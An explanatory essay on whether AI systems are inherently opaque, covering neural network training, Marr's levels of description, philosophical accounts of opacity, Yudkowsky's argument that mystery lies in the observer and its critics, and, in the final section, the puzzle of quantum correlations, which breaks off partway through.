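# Must AI systems be mysterious and complex? Accepting their outputs and understanding them

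## What is known and unknown about a trained neural network

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a large collection of numbers, which a training procedure sets automatically from examples. Chatbots, image recognisers and the strongest chess programs all contain such networks, and the people who build them often cannot say why a finished network gives one answer rather than another. Many people think artificial intelligence has to be mysterious, because the systems are too complex or because intelligence itself is beyond explanation, and that the sensible course is to accept what works. Whether they are right depends first on what a network is and how much of it people can already see.

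### Units, weights and training

A network consists of units, or artificial neurons. Each unit receives some numbers, multiplies each of them by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the total. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, gives the general formula, which for a unit with two inputs comes to

output = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, w₁ and w₂ are the weights, and g is the activation function. A common choice of g leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative total into zero. Units sit in layers, and each layer's outputs serve as the next layer's inputs, so the whole network amounts to one very long formula. The function g is what makes the layers worth having: without it, any stack of them would boil down to a single weighted sum.

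The weights, or parameters, determine what the formula computes. According to Buijsman and Durán's *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (2024), a typical network has millions of them and the largest have trillions.

Training usually starts from random weights. The network processes an example, and a formula called the loss measures how far its output is from the right answer. Gradient descent then finds, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight increased slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In a network with many layers, backpropagation calculates these rates of change by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards from the output layer.

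For example, a single unit might have inputs 2 and 1, weights 0.4 and 0.2, and a right answer of 2. The weighted sum is 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1. This is positive, so g returns it unchanged and the output is 1. The squared-error loss is (1 − 2)² = 1. The rate at which the loss changes with a weight is 2 × (output − right answer) × (that weight's input), which is −4 for the first weight and −2 for the second. Both rates are negative, so raising either weight lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.05, the weights increase by 0.2 and 0.1, to 0.6 and 0.3. The same inputs now give an output of 1.5, and the loss falls from 1 to 0.25.

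Further updates on this example would bring the weights close to 0.8 and 0.4, where the output is 2. Weights of 1 and 0 would also give 2, as would weights of 0 and 2. These are different rules, because the unit ignores its second input with weights of 1 and 0, and its first input with weights of 0 and 2. A correct output on the training example therefore does not show which rule the unit follows. To find out, one has to look at the weights, which is enough when there are two of them but not when there are a billion.

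Language models are trained by the same procedure on a vast scale. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that the model predicts the word that follows a snippet of text, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more likely, and this happens trillions of times. Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, compares the work to growing tomatoes, because a gardener can water and weed a plant and still not know how it works.

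### What the developers know and what they lack

The developers of a network have a great deal of information about it:

- the architecture, meaning how many layers and units there are and which units feed which;
- the training rule, and the data they ran it on;
- the value of every weight;
- the activation (the output) of every unit, for any input they care to try.

None of this takes special insight. Duede and Davey (2024) note in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* that students in a first machine-learning course often have to implement backpropagation themselves. Quanta Magazine compares having a network's weights and activations to having a perfect map of someone's brain and an electrode on each neuron.

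With these facts, a developer can explain any output by listing every multiplication and addition between the input and the output. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls this list the "straightforward explanation" and notes that it is a formal proof that the input yields the output. But it is usually a bad explanation, because it is very long and doesn't help the reader understand the output.

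Developers usually do not know the algorithm that the weights carry out, meaning the steps and internal representations that lead from the question to the answer, at a scale a person can follow. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Kathleen Creel considers a network that classifies images. Someone with the weights and a new image could trace the computation through thousands of units, layer by layer, and arrive at the network's classification. They would still not know why the network classified the image correctly, how much each unit contributed, or why another network classifies images differently.

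This ignorance causes practical problems. Buijsman and Durán discuss a network that replaced part of a climate model. It was highly accurate on test data but failed when sea-surface temperatures rose more than 4 kelvin, beyond anything in its training data. The test scores gave little indication that this would happen, but someone who knew what the network had learned from its data might have foreseen it.

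### Three levels of description

In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book on vision, the neuroscientist David Marr (1982) argued that completely understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels. The task level, which Marr called computational theory, covers what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers how the device represents its inputs and outputs and the steps that turn one into the other. The implementation level covers how a physical machine carries out those steps.

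A hand-written chess engine with no neural network is easy to describe at every level. Its task is to pick a strong move. Its algorithm is to look ahead through possible moves and replies, score the position at the end of each sequence with a formula that gives points for each type of piece and for a well-protected king, and choose the move that leaves it best off if the opponent always makes the strongest reply. Its implementation is compiled code on a processor, with the board stored as strings of bits. Now suppose a neural network replaces the engine, taking a position as input and producing a move as output.

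| Level | Hand-written chess engine | Network that picks moves directly |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Pick a strong move | Pick a strong move |
| Algorithm | Look ahead, score the positions, assume the best reply | Not apparent from the weights; researchers have to work it out |
| Implementation | Compiled code on a processor | Known weights and known arithmetic on a graphics chip |

The gap is in the middle row. Complete knowledge of the bottom row does not fill it, because the levels are only loosely coupled. In one of Marr's examples, a child who adds two numbers from right to left and carries digits may be using the same algorithm as a supermarket cash register. Another of his examples is a computer that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built out of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, which runs the standard unbeatable algorithm for tic-tac-toe. Marr also remarked that somebody who records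 the behaviour of single elements inside an ordinary computer is unlikely to discover what any of them is doing. In that respect the ordinary computer is no easier to read than the network, but a programmer wrote its software and can explain it.

A machine-learning system involves two algorithms: gradient descent, which produces the weights, and whatever algorithm the trained network runs. The second is at issue here, and *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) warns against confusing the two. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes an example from earlier work on Deep Q-Networks, a system that learns to play video games. That work applied Marr's levels to the learning process, with the learning algorithm as the middle level. This is a fair account of how the system learns, but it doesn't explain how the trained network plays. Without some interpretation of the network's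 insides, the 2024 paper argues, one can only point to lists of numbers as the "representations" and to the entire calculation as the "algorithm", a description that fits every network.

Marr's scheme does not fit networks perfectly. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, so a good explanation may have to mix the two. A programmer writing a chess engine keeps the search procedure separate from the details of the chip, but nothing in gradient descent enforces such a separation. A network may not always contain a clean textbook algorithm, but that would not rule out finding other structure in it.

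### Opacity, and for whom

Philosophers call systems of this kind "opaque", and the definition they cite most often comes from an article about computer simulations. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know some epistemically relevant element of the process at that time. Which elements are relevant depends on the case and the person. One mathematician may need a particular step in a proof to see that the theorem holds, while another finds it too trivial to mention.

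Under this definition, something is opaque only to a particular person at a particular time. The definition also sets a low bar, since something is opaque to a person who is missing just one relevant element, as well as to a person who is missing nearly all of them.

Humphreys also defines a stronger kind of opacity. A process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements of the process. He thinks most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice. But "in practice" seems weaker than "impossible". In the same article, he accepts that if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that now require simulation, the opacity between a model based on those equations and its application would disappear.

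The reason a person lacks this knowledge also matters. In a 2016 article on machine learning, Jenna Burrell separated three sources of opacity. A company or government may keep a system secret. The person may not be able to read code or mathematics. Or even an expert with full access may be unable to understand the computation because of its scale and character, since optimisation over a huge number of dimensions does not match the way people reason. Disclosure would end the secrecy and teaching would supply the skill, but neither would help the expert. For most users of commercial chatbots, secrecy is the first obstacle. Many companies do not publish their weights, so the developers know much more about a network than the public does.

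Creel asks what a skilled person with full access to a system might still not know about it. She answers that transparency has three forms.

- *Algorithmic* transparency, which she also calls functional, is knowledge of which algorithm the program carries out. Climate models tend to lose it through "kludges", patches that programmers add because they make the model run and for no theoretical reason.
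- *Structural* transparency is knowledge of how the code realises the algorithm. When cosmologists ran the same calculation in two standard software packages and compared the results, they found coding errors that their field had not known about.
- *Run* transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with the actual hardware and data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and no amount of study of the algorithm or the code would reveal it.

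Creel based the algorithmic and run forms loosely on Marr's lower two levels. Her main claim is that having one form does not guarantee having another. Here she disagrees with Humphreys, who suggested in an earlier book that slowing a computation down until a person could examine each step would make it transparent. Creel replies that examining a long program this way could take more than a lifetime, and that even a person who finished might not see how the steps combine to produce the result.

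Creel allows that in a small network one can know how the code produces the output without knowing the learned algorithm. Duede and Davey are stricter, arguing that if nobody knows the algorithm, nobody can see how the weights realise it, so structural transparency is missing too. The disagreement seems to be more about the word "structural" than about networks, as both accounts treat the algorithm as unknown.

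### Mysterious and complex

Whether something is mysterious depends on what the observer knows about it, while complexity is a property of the thing itself. Roughly, something is complex if even its shortest full description is long, though there are several ways to make that exact. Something can be either mysterious or complex without being both, although people often use the two words together as if one implied the other.

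A page of the digits of pi, starting from the thousandth decimal place, is mysterious to a reader who does not know where it came from. It looks like random noise, and the reader cannot predict the next digit or explain why any digit is there. Yet a program of a few lines can print the whole page. Telling the reader what the digits are removes most of the mystery without changing the digits.

The proof of the four-colour theorem is complex but not mysterious. According to the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the theorem to a check on 1,834 graphs (arrangements of points and connecting lines), which took a computer over a month. The proof is too long for any mathematician to verify by hand. Duede and Davey still class the computation as transparent, because Appel and Haken understood exactly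 what the computer was doing. It tested each graph on their list as they would have, only faster.

A large neural network has an enormous number of weights and is also mysterious to nearly everyone, and it is tempting to treat the size as the cause of the mystery. That may be right, but it needs an argument. The popular view of AI in fact contains three claims, and they need different kinds of support:

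1. **AI is opaque now.** This is a claim about present-day people and present-day systems, and it stands or falls with what researchers can currently explain. On Humphreys' definition it is true of large networks, though the definition leaves open how much is missing, and Kroll, in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, argues that algorithms are fundamentally understandable.
2. **AI must always be opaque.** This is a claim of essential opacity. A list of things that nobody can explain today does not establish it. It takes a reason why better tools, better mathematics and more time would all fail.
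3. **We should therefore stop asking.** This is advice. Humphreys came near to it in his earlier book. Where nobody can remove the opacity, he held, as Creel reports, computational science has to "abandon the insistence on epistemic transparency". Creel calls that premature and unnecessary.

People might gain a lot from understanding part of a network even if they could never understand all of it, so permanent opacity alone does not justify the advice. The advice could still be sound if researchers could in principle explain everything, since it may be reasonable to rely on a system for years before anyone does.

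## Whether the mystery lies in the machine or in the observer

In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (December 2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist best known for warning that advanced AI could be catastrophic, argued that people who call intelligence a mystery are mostly describing themselves. The essay appeared on a blog he then shared with the economist Robin Hanson, during their long debate about the future of AI. Both men wrote before anyone had built a program that could talk like a person.

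### Yudkowsky's argument

The essay opens with a conversation that Yudkowsky once had with a man outside the field, parts of which he had also heard from AI professionals. The man asked whether Yudkowsky was using neural networks, and Yudkowsky said emphatically not. But neural networks were wonderful, the man protested: they solved problems, and nobody had any idea how. Yudkowsky gave a two-step answer:

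1. When somebody does not know how a thing works, that tells us about the person's mind and not about the thing.
2. So nobody's ignorance of how a network solves a problem can be what makes the network work better.

The man then argued instead that intelligence is too difficult to understand, so people will have to build it without understanding it. Yudkowsky replied that even if they managed it, they would have no way to predict that the result would be good. The man then suggested duplicating the brain neuron by neuron, since humans are the only intelligent systems we know. Yudkowsky compared this to trying to build a flying machine when all you know about flight is that birds do it. Someone who has the concept of aerodynamic lift can see how something might fly without being exactly like a bird.

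He then lists five proposals for building AI that he had come across:

- Calculate how many operations the brain performs per second, buy a supercomputer that matches it, and run the most advanced neural network algorithms on it.
- Wait until the internet is complex enough for intelligence to emerge from it.
- Program in a huge number of common-sense facts, until intelligence emerges from those.
- Scan a brain in enough detail to build a copy.
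- Evolve an AI, since natural selection produced the brain.

According to Yudkowsky, the proposals all let people believe they can build an AI without understanding how intelligence works. He grants that copying the brain and evolving an AI would both work eventually, although evolution might take a computer the size of the Moon. He objects to the habit of mind, which he compares to imagining that one will hit the problem with a really big rock. One acquaintance, for example, held that AI would come as soon as somebody spent a quadrillion dollars on it, and not before.

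He attributes the habit to the mind projection fallacy, the physicist E. T. Jaynes's name for mistaking a feature of one's own knowledge for a feature of the world. Intelligence looks impenetrable and chaotic to a person who doesn't know how it works. The person mistakes this impression for a fact about intelligence and concludes that the problem is intractable, when they are entitled to conclude only "I am ignorant."

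The word "complexity" can hide the same gap. In another essay, hosted on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky recalls asking Marcello, a future colleague, how an AI might work out for itself how to solve a Rubik's Cube. Marcello began by listing things the AI would need complexity to do. Yudkowsky told him not to use the word, because calling a machine complex gives no reason to expect it to solve the cube rather than fail. Yudkowsky accepts that complexity has exact mathematical definitions and proper uses, but here Marcello was using the word in place of an explanation. The two men later agreed to say "magic" whenever they reached a step they did not understand, since neither would mistake that for an explanation.

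The 2008 essay ends by comparing AI research to alchemy. Yudkowsky suspects that most alchemists thought their subject was very difficult rather than mysterious. They memorised things one could do with acid and lamented how hard it was to make the Philosopher's Stone, without realising that they were missing chemistry. Once scientists understood chemistry, the work became much easier, and they had a better idea of what could and couldn't be done. He thought AI researchers of every school were still at the alchemical stage. Advocates of neural networks criticised the older school, which programmed in explicit logic, for not being parallel or fuzzy enough. They could not criticise it for failing to explain how its deductions would produce intelligence, because they had no such explanation for their own networks.

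### What follows from the premise, and what does not

Yudkowsky's conclusion about neural networks is right. A network's output depends on its weights and its input, not on what anybody knows about it. A copy used by someone who has worked out the network's algorithm will give the same answers as a copy used by someone who hasn't.

The enthusiast may have been close to a better idea, though. Programmers can write a solution by hand only if somebody knows how to solve the problem. Training has no such requirement, so people use it for problems that nobody knows how to program, and a network that solves one of these will naturally be baffling. Bafflement and success therefore occur together without one causing the other. The advantage comes from a method that does not require anyone to understand the solution, and someone who later came to understand it would lose nothing by doing so.

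Ignorance is in the mind, but the thing itself may make that ignorance hard to remove. A record of a million coin tosses, for example, almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Somebody who cannot recite the record is ignorant of it, largely because it is so long. So the premise does not show that people can understand networks, or intelligence, any time soon or in a few words.

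Hanson made a similar point in the comments. Insight is powerful, he wrote, but "some systems can just be a mass of details", and the only way to master those systems is to master the details. He added that anyone relying on future insights for AI has to ask how many it would take and how often they come along, and he did not find the track record encouraging. Yudkowsky answered that Hanson was mixing two questions, and that one should ask whether compact insights exist before asking whether people are likely to find them in a reasonable time. That is a fair way to divide the problem, but intelligence could still be a mass of details. Ruling that out would require evidence about intelligence itself, which a premise about ignorance does not provide.

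### Building what nobody understands

The forum LessWrong later reran the essay for discussion with a short summary from its wiki, which stated that to make actual progress, "you need to truly understand" what you are trying to make. One commenter replied, "No you don't," arguing that machine learning routinely produces algorithms that outperform other methods even though people do not understand them. The commenter thought Yudkowsky was stating a preference about research as if it were a certainty. But the commenter was objecting to the wiki's sentence, which is stronger than anything in the essay, where Yudkowsky allows that people might succeed without understanding.

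Large language models have largely proved the commenter right, as their developers acknowledge. Samuel Arbesman argued a decade ago in his book *Overcomplicated* that people were already building technologies they did not fully understand. His *‘Naches’ for our Machines* collects some of the developers' statements. In it, OpenAI describes AI as "grown more than designed", the product of one simple optimisation step and a vast amount of computing. It adds that researchers can discover "little mechanisms" inside the system but cannot describe its overall action in a way they fully understand.

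Language models succeeded by combining neural networks, very large computers and an enormous amount of text. This method is closest to the supercomputer plan at the top of Yudkowsky's list, with some of the common-sense plan mixed in. It was not one of the methods he had granted would eventually succeed, such as copying a brain or rerunning evolution.

Hanson did not foresee it either. In *Shared AI Wins*, published the day before Yudkowsky's essay, he called it "pure fantasy" that human-level intelligence could come from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. People still dispute whether language models have human-level intelligence, and their data is not exactly raw, since most of it is human writing. Hanson seems to have been right when he said in the comments on that post that an AI would have to inherit big chunks of what humans have already worked out.

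The developers understand the training procedure, but Yudkowsky's warning about prediction in the dialogue has held up better than his doubts about the method. OpenAI calls its large training runs experiments and admits that the results sometimes surprise it. The blogger segyges points out that nobody can tell from the training code what poem the finished network will write, or what it will do if it doesn't comply, so people find out by trying.

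The comparison with alchemy fits only in part, because alchemists never made gold, whereas AI developers have made something that works. Steam engines may be a closer parallel. Engineers built and improved them for about a century before Sadi Carnot worked out a theory of heat engines in 1824. His theory showed that there is a limit to how efficient any such engine can be, which engineers could not have known without it.

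### The case that intelligence is intelligible

*Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an essay on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives four reasons to think there is something general to understand about intelligence. By 2025 the success of language models had become a reason to doubt this, because attempts to understand intelligence had led to years of dead ends, while growing ever larger networks had worked.

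One is historical. Scientists and philosophers have often declared something beyond explanation, and the declarations have an extremely poor record.

Another reason to think intelligence can be understood is that it shows regularities. People in the ancient world could have guessed that fire was explicable, because it burned in many places and in similar ways each time. Last week's winning lottery numbers, by contrast, came up once, and there is little behind them to understand. Intelligence is like fire in that it appears in every human, and roughly the same genes produced the brains of people who chipped handaxes and of people who designed nuclear reactors. If neuroscientists had found a separate brain area for each skill, they could reasonably suspect that there were no deep principles. The regularities are good evidence that some common mechanism exists, but a description of it could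 still be long, as it is for the human liver, which is also similar from person to person.

The essay also points out that hardly anything connects science's detailed descriptions of single neurons with everyday explanations of people, such as that Bob went to the shop alone because he was angry with Alice. It offers some evidence that there is structure to find between the two. Your mother can predict your behaviour better than the best formal model of a brain, so your behaviour must have a structure that a person can know without simulating your neurons. Some people with amnesia repeatedly tell the same joke word for word, which suggests that a stable calculation produces it. But your mother cannot write down how she makes her predictions, and nobody can read her brain either. Her example shows that one complicated system can learn the structure of another, and leaves open whether anybody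 can state that structure.

The last reason, and the one the essay gives most weight, is that researchers have already made progress. Most people feel that "my neighbour is a witch; she did it" is simpler than Maxwell's equations for electricity but a worse explanation. Computer scientists can say exactly why, by measuring the length of the message or program needed to state a hypothesis and weighing that against how well the hypothesis fits the evidence. People also completely understand some machines. The builders of IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, coded it by hand and could say what each part was for. These achievements show that parts of intelligence are intelligible, and that a machine can outplay every human at chess without being a mystery to its makers. But they concern only ideal reasoning and one board game, and they leave open how a brain or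 a language model manages to reason.

The essay concedes that there may be no complete and short description of how a language model works, that the machinery behind a single behaviour might be spread over a thousand places in the network, and that scientists might still find ChatGPT hard to understand after decades of study. It maintains that this would not make intelligence unintelligible, and uses burning logs to explain why. No two logs burn exactly alike. An ancient philosopher who watched a hundred of them might conclude that nobody would ever fully understand fire, and perhaps nobody will ever be able to say which splinter becomes the first ember to float off to the west. But the philosopher would be wrong to conclude that people could never learn what fire is, why it happens or how to control it.

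The comparison with fire is a good one, and it also shows how large the concession is. A theory of intelligence, like the theory of fire, would cover what all the cases have in common. But someone who relies on a particular model often wants to know about a single case, such as whether the model will go wrong on this patient's records. Chemistry does not predict whether a particular log will throw out an ember, and people use a fireguard to manage that risk.

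### Vitalism and the cases nobody counts

The main historical example in the essay is vitalism, the belief that chemistry and physics could never account for living things. Its eminent supporters included the physicist Lord Kelvin, who wrote in 1903 that biologists were coming back to something beyond physical and chemical forces, and that this "unknown thing is a vital principle". Biologists later explained heredity and metabolism without such a principle.

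But it is hard to see how history could have gone the other way. If something really is beyond human understanding, it stays on the list of unsolved problems, and optimists can always say that science has not explained it yet. A claim that something is inexplicable is settled only when somebody explains the thing, which proves the claim wrong. Suppose people had declared twenty things inexplicable and science had since explained twelve of them. All twelve settled claims would be wrong, a failure rate of 100%. The true rate could be as low as 60%, if the remaining eight really are inexplicable, and the record to date would look exactly the same.

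Some claims of impossibility have been proved. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no single procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether the program will eventually stop. The philosopher Colin McGinn, who defends the view that some things are permanent mysteries to humans, holds that we can be certain some things are unknowable, such as the exact temperature of a particular volume. Limits like these are real, but they still leave room for understanding. Programmers understand plenty of individual programs despite Turing's result, and physicists understand temperature even if they cannot know its exact value in a particular volume.

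McGinn also describes a much weaker position, that something may be a permanent mystery *for all we know*. No list of past successes can refute that, but it also gives us little reason to stop investigating.

Vitalism is also an awkward example for anyone who hopes that the explanation of intelligence will be short, because life turned out to involve no vital force but a colossal amount of detail. In a passage that Arbesman quotes, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares language models to living things. It says that the basic principles of evolution are straightforward but the mechanisms it produces are "spectacularly intricate", and that simple training algorithms likewise seem to give rise to complex mechanisms inside language models. Both Yudkowsky and Hanson can therefore cite biology, Yudkowsky as a mystery that science dissolved and Hanson as a mass of details.

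A more modest version of the historical argument still holds. Kelvin and many others were confident that certain things could never be explained, and those things were later explained. Since people often feel this way about things that do have explanations, the feeling is weak evidence that no explanation exists. This conclusion needs only the solved cases, so it doesn't matter how many unsolved ones the record leaves out. It is a sufficient reply to anyone whose only reason for calling intelligence inexplicable is that they cannot imagine the explanation, but not to Hanson, who had a different reason.

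### "We designed and built them"

Other critics reject the talk of mystery for the opposite reason, that people already understand neural networks. In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, a preprint from Radboud University in the Netherlands, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) write that it is "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst" to apply mysterianism, the idea that humans cannot understand the human mind, to engineered systems. They argue that people know the mechanism of a network because they designed and built it, and that they also know what it is for and which mathematical function it is supposed to approximate. Experts understand pendulums and databases even though these, like networks, behave in ways that nobody can predict or control. Guest and her colleagues also argue that "understanding" has no technical meaning in these discussions, and they suspect that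 companies exploit the word to sell AI by making it seem mysterious.

They are right that understanding does not require prediction. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, follows short equations but moves chaotically. A physicist who cannot predict its position a minute from now still understands it. Their suspicion about motives is also reasonable, since a chief executive who expresses wonder that nobody understands the company's product may be hoping to raise its share price.

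The argument from building is weaker. People chose the architecture and the training rule, but nobody chose the weights, which determine what a network does. For this reason, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes networks as grown rather than built, and likens studying them to natural science. Even ordinary code can become hard to understand for the people responsible for it. Arbesman quotes an anonymous programmer whose company began using AI agents for all its coding. A year later, according to the programmer, the company had about three times as much code, and nobody could explain how most of it worked.

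Access to the mechanism does not settle the question either. David Bau, who studies the inside of neural networks at Northeastern University, calls the situation "an embarrassment of data" in *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, an interview with Yascha Mounk. A neuroscientist can take five years to examine a handful of neurons in a mouse, while a computer scientist can look at billions of signals in a network within minutes. The hard part is working out what information those signals carry and which of it the network uses.

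A blogger with a background in neuroscience and computer science, who writes as kripken, published a detailed reply to the preprint in June 2026. In terms of Marr's levels, Guest and her colleagues are right about the task at the top and the arithmetic at the bottom, but they leave out the algorithm in the middle. The reply shows why this matters with the example of a bet on a chess game against a computer. If you know that the program looks only three moves ahead, you can set up a threat that takes four moves to arrive, and the program will not detect it in time. If you know that it plays from a memorised list of positions, you can make a few odd moves to take it off the list. You cannot learn either fact from knowing that the program plays chess or how its processor works. Even somebody with the source code would search it for such facts. People who train a network to play chess supply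 examples of good output, but do not specify how far it should look ahead, or whether it should look ahead at all.

Guest and her colleagues argue against this in a preprint that kripken quotes. A single unit does much the same calculation as logistic regression, a standard statistical formula that turns a weighted total into a probability. Experts understand logistic regression. If they understand one unit, Guest and her colleagues ask, what changes when there are hundreds or thousands?

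What changes is the range of things the units can compute, and a tiny case is enough to show it. Suppose that a network has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and that it should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A single unit forms the total w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, where b is a constant, and its output never falls as the total rises. The four possible totals are:

| Inputs | Total | Wanted output |
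|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | b | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | w₁ + b | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | w₂ + b | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | w₁ + w₂ + b | 0 |

For the unit to be right every time, both totals in the middle rows must be larger than both totals in the outer rows. But the two middle totals have the same sum as the two outer totals, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, so no choice of weights works.

Three units can manage it. With the common activation function g, which turns negative totals into zero, let the first two units compute

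h₁ = g(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = g(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

while the third outputs g(h₁ − 2h₂). With inputs 1 and 0, h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, so the output is 1. With inputs 1 and 1, h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1, so the output is 0. In words, the network counts the inputs that are on and cancels the count if it reaches two. That sentence describes the algorithm. It is about how the three units fit together, and a person could know everything about each unit separately without having noticed it.

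Larger networks can compute much more. Mathematicians have proved that a big enough network with at least one layer between input and output can approximate any reasonably well-behaved function, and that networks run in a loop can in principle carry out any computation a computer can. These proofs show what some network could do without showing what training finds, and kripken treats that gap as one more thing that nobody knows. The reply also compares networks with gases, since physicists who already had the laws for single particles still learned a great deal by developing statistical mechanics, the theory of how huge numbers of particles behave together.

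In another passage that kripken quotes, Guest and her colleagues accept that people do not understand one thing, the data stored in compressed form inside the model. The reply is that compression needs an algorithm. A chess network might reduce each position to a count of the pieces, with 3 points for a knight and 5 for a rook, and discard where they stand. The writer Ted Chiang gives the example of a file of a million sums. Probably the best way to shrink it is to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator, which can then do sums that were never in the file. We can therefore know that a network compresses its data without knowing which method it uses, and the method determines how it handles new cases.

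kripken attributes the disagreement to the word "understanding" and declines to call the preprint's use of it wrong. That seems generous, because although Guest and her colleagues may define the word as they like, they conclude that experts already grasp how these systems work, and someone betting on the chess game would notice something missing from that understanding. Some people also argue that networks might be conscious because nobody understands them, and kripken is firmer in agreeing with the preprint that this does not follow.

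Robin K. Hill, a computer scientist at the University of Wyoming, denied the mystery on other grounds in 2023, on the blog of *Communications of the ACM*. A network that recognises dogs puzzles people because its units don't seem to stand for a wet nose, ears or fur. Hill asks why they should, since people once sorted personalities by blood, bile, melancholy and phlegm, and nobody would expect to find those in a network. She considers deep learning a "white box" that starts to look mysterious when we try and fail to force it into our own concepts.

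Hill, like Yudkowsky, puts the mystery in the observer. He concluded from this that people should get to work on understanding intelligence, but she concludes that the search for meaningful units is misguided. Her warning about human concepts is sensible, but researchers can check whether a given network contains any of them. In chess networks, they have found quantities that correspond to piece values and to whether the queen can be captured.

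### A problem declared solved

*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, another essay on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes a claim that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made to the US president in a 2023 briefing and later repeated in a statement to the UK Parliament. The firm acknowledged that advocates of safety guidelines often call AI a black box, but said that unspecified "recent advancements" had "resolved" this problem. No advance of that size had occurred. The firm's position also differs from that of Guest and her colleagues, who hold that engineers understood networks all along.

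Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team that tries to reverse-engineer networks, answered that almost any machine-learning researcher "should have known that this statement was false". Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had made the same claim at a US Senate forum, admitted when pressed that it was untrue. The programmer John Carmack, one of more than a dozen signatories, said that he had not proofread the statement and that it was "clearly incorrect". As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, neither the firm nor any signatory has contacted either government to correct it.

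In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argued that networks seem opaque largely because of bad tools and a failure of imagination. Part of his evidence, as Hindustan Times reports in *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, comes from GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 307,200 neurons. At OpenAI in 2023 he could interpret 1.7% of them. After studying a random sample of 500 with newer AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% have one main meaning. The model's weights did not change in those three years, so if the estimate is right, much of the mystery lay in the observer.

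The two percentages may not measure quite the same thing. Cammarata himself calls the essay a working hypothesis, with a technical paper still to come. Nanda found the work interesting but thought it defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He also doubts that labeling single neurons can guarantee a complete understanding of the network. A neuron that responds to pointed objects may be easy to label, but the label will not show what the network does when that neuron fires together with others.

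## Simple theories that are hard to grasp: the case of quantum mechanics

People who find neural networks baffling can attribute this to the networks' size. Quantum mechanics, the theory of how light, atoms and electrons behave, also baffles people, but its basic rules fit on a page, so size cannot be the reason. A page of the digits of pi becomes much less mysterious once the reader learns the short program that printed it. Physicists have had the equivalent of that program for quantum mechanics since the mid-1920s, yet many who use the theory every day say they do not understand it.

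### Two photons and three settings

Mermin (1985), in *Is the Moon there when nobody looks?*, uses an imaginary machine to present the puzzle to people who know no physics. A source in the middle sends one particle to a detector on the left and another to a detector on the right. Each detector has a switch with settings 1, 2 and 3, and flashes red or green when its particle arrives. Apart from the particles, nothing connects the source and the detectors. In each run, somebody sets both switches at random, presses a button on the source, and records the settings and colours.

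A laboratory version uses photons, the particles of light. Each detector measures a photon's polarisation, the direction in which the light vibrates, and the three settings are three angles 120 degrees apart. Quantum mechanics predicts the results from four rules:

1. Everything that could happen has an *amplitude*, a number that may be positive or negative. (The full theory also uses complex numbers, but this experiment doesn't need them.)
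2. The source produces pairs in a joint state with two parts, "both horizontal" and "both vertical", each with amplitude 1/√2.
3. For a horizontal photon, a detector at angle α has amplitude cos α for red and −sin α for green. For a vertical photon, the amplitudes are sin α and cos α.
4. To get the probability of a result, multiply the amplitudes along each way it could come about, add the products, and square the total.

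Suppose the detectors are at angles α and β. Both can flash red by way of the horizontal part or the vertical part, so the total amplitude is

(cos α cos β + sin α sin β)/√2 = cos(α − β)/√2

and its square is ½cos²(α − β). The same steps give the same probability for two greens. The lights therefore agree with probability cos²(α − β). With equal settings the angle between the detectors is 0 and the probability is 1, so the lights always agree. With different settings the cosine is −½, and they agree 1/4 of the time.

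The amplitudes represent more than our ignorance of which kind of pair the source has sent. If half the pairs were simply horizontal and half vertical, we would square the amplitudes first and add the resulting probabilities afterwards. With both detectors at 120 degrees, a horizontal photon would give red with probability 1/4 and green with probability 3/4. Two such photons would agree (1/4)² + (3/4)² = 5/8 of the time, and so would two vertical ones, whereas real pairs agree every time.

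### Why pre-set instructions fail

We can easily think of an explanation for the perfect agreement at equal settings. If somebody puts each glove of a pair in a separate parcel, whoever finds the left glove in one parcel knows that the other holds the right one. In 1948, the physicist Max Born similarly suggested to Einstein that objects far apart may be related because they have a common origin.

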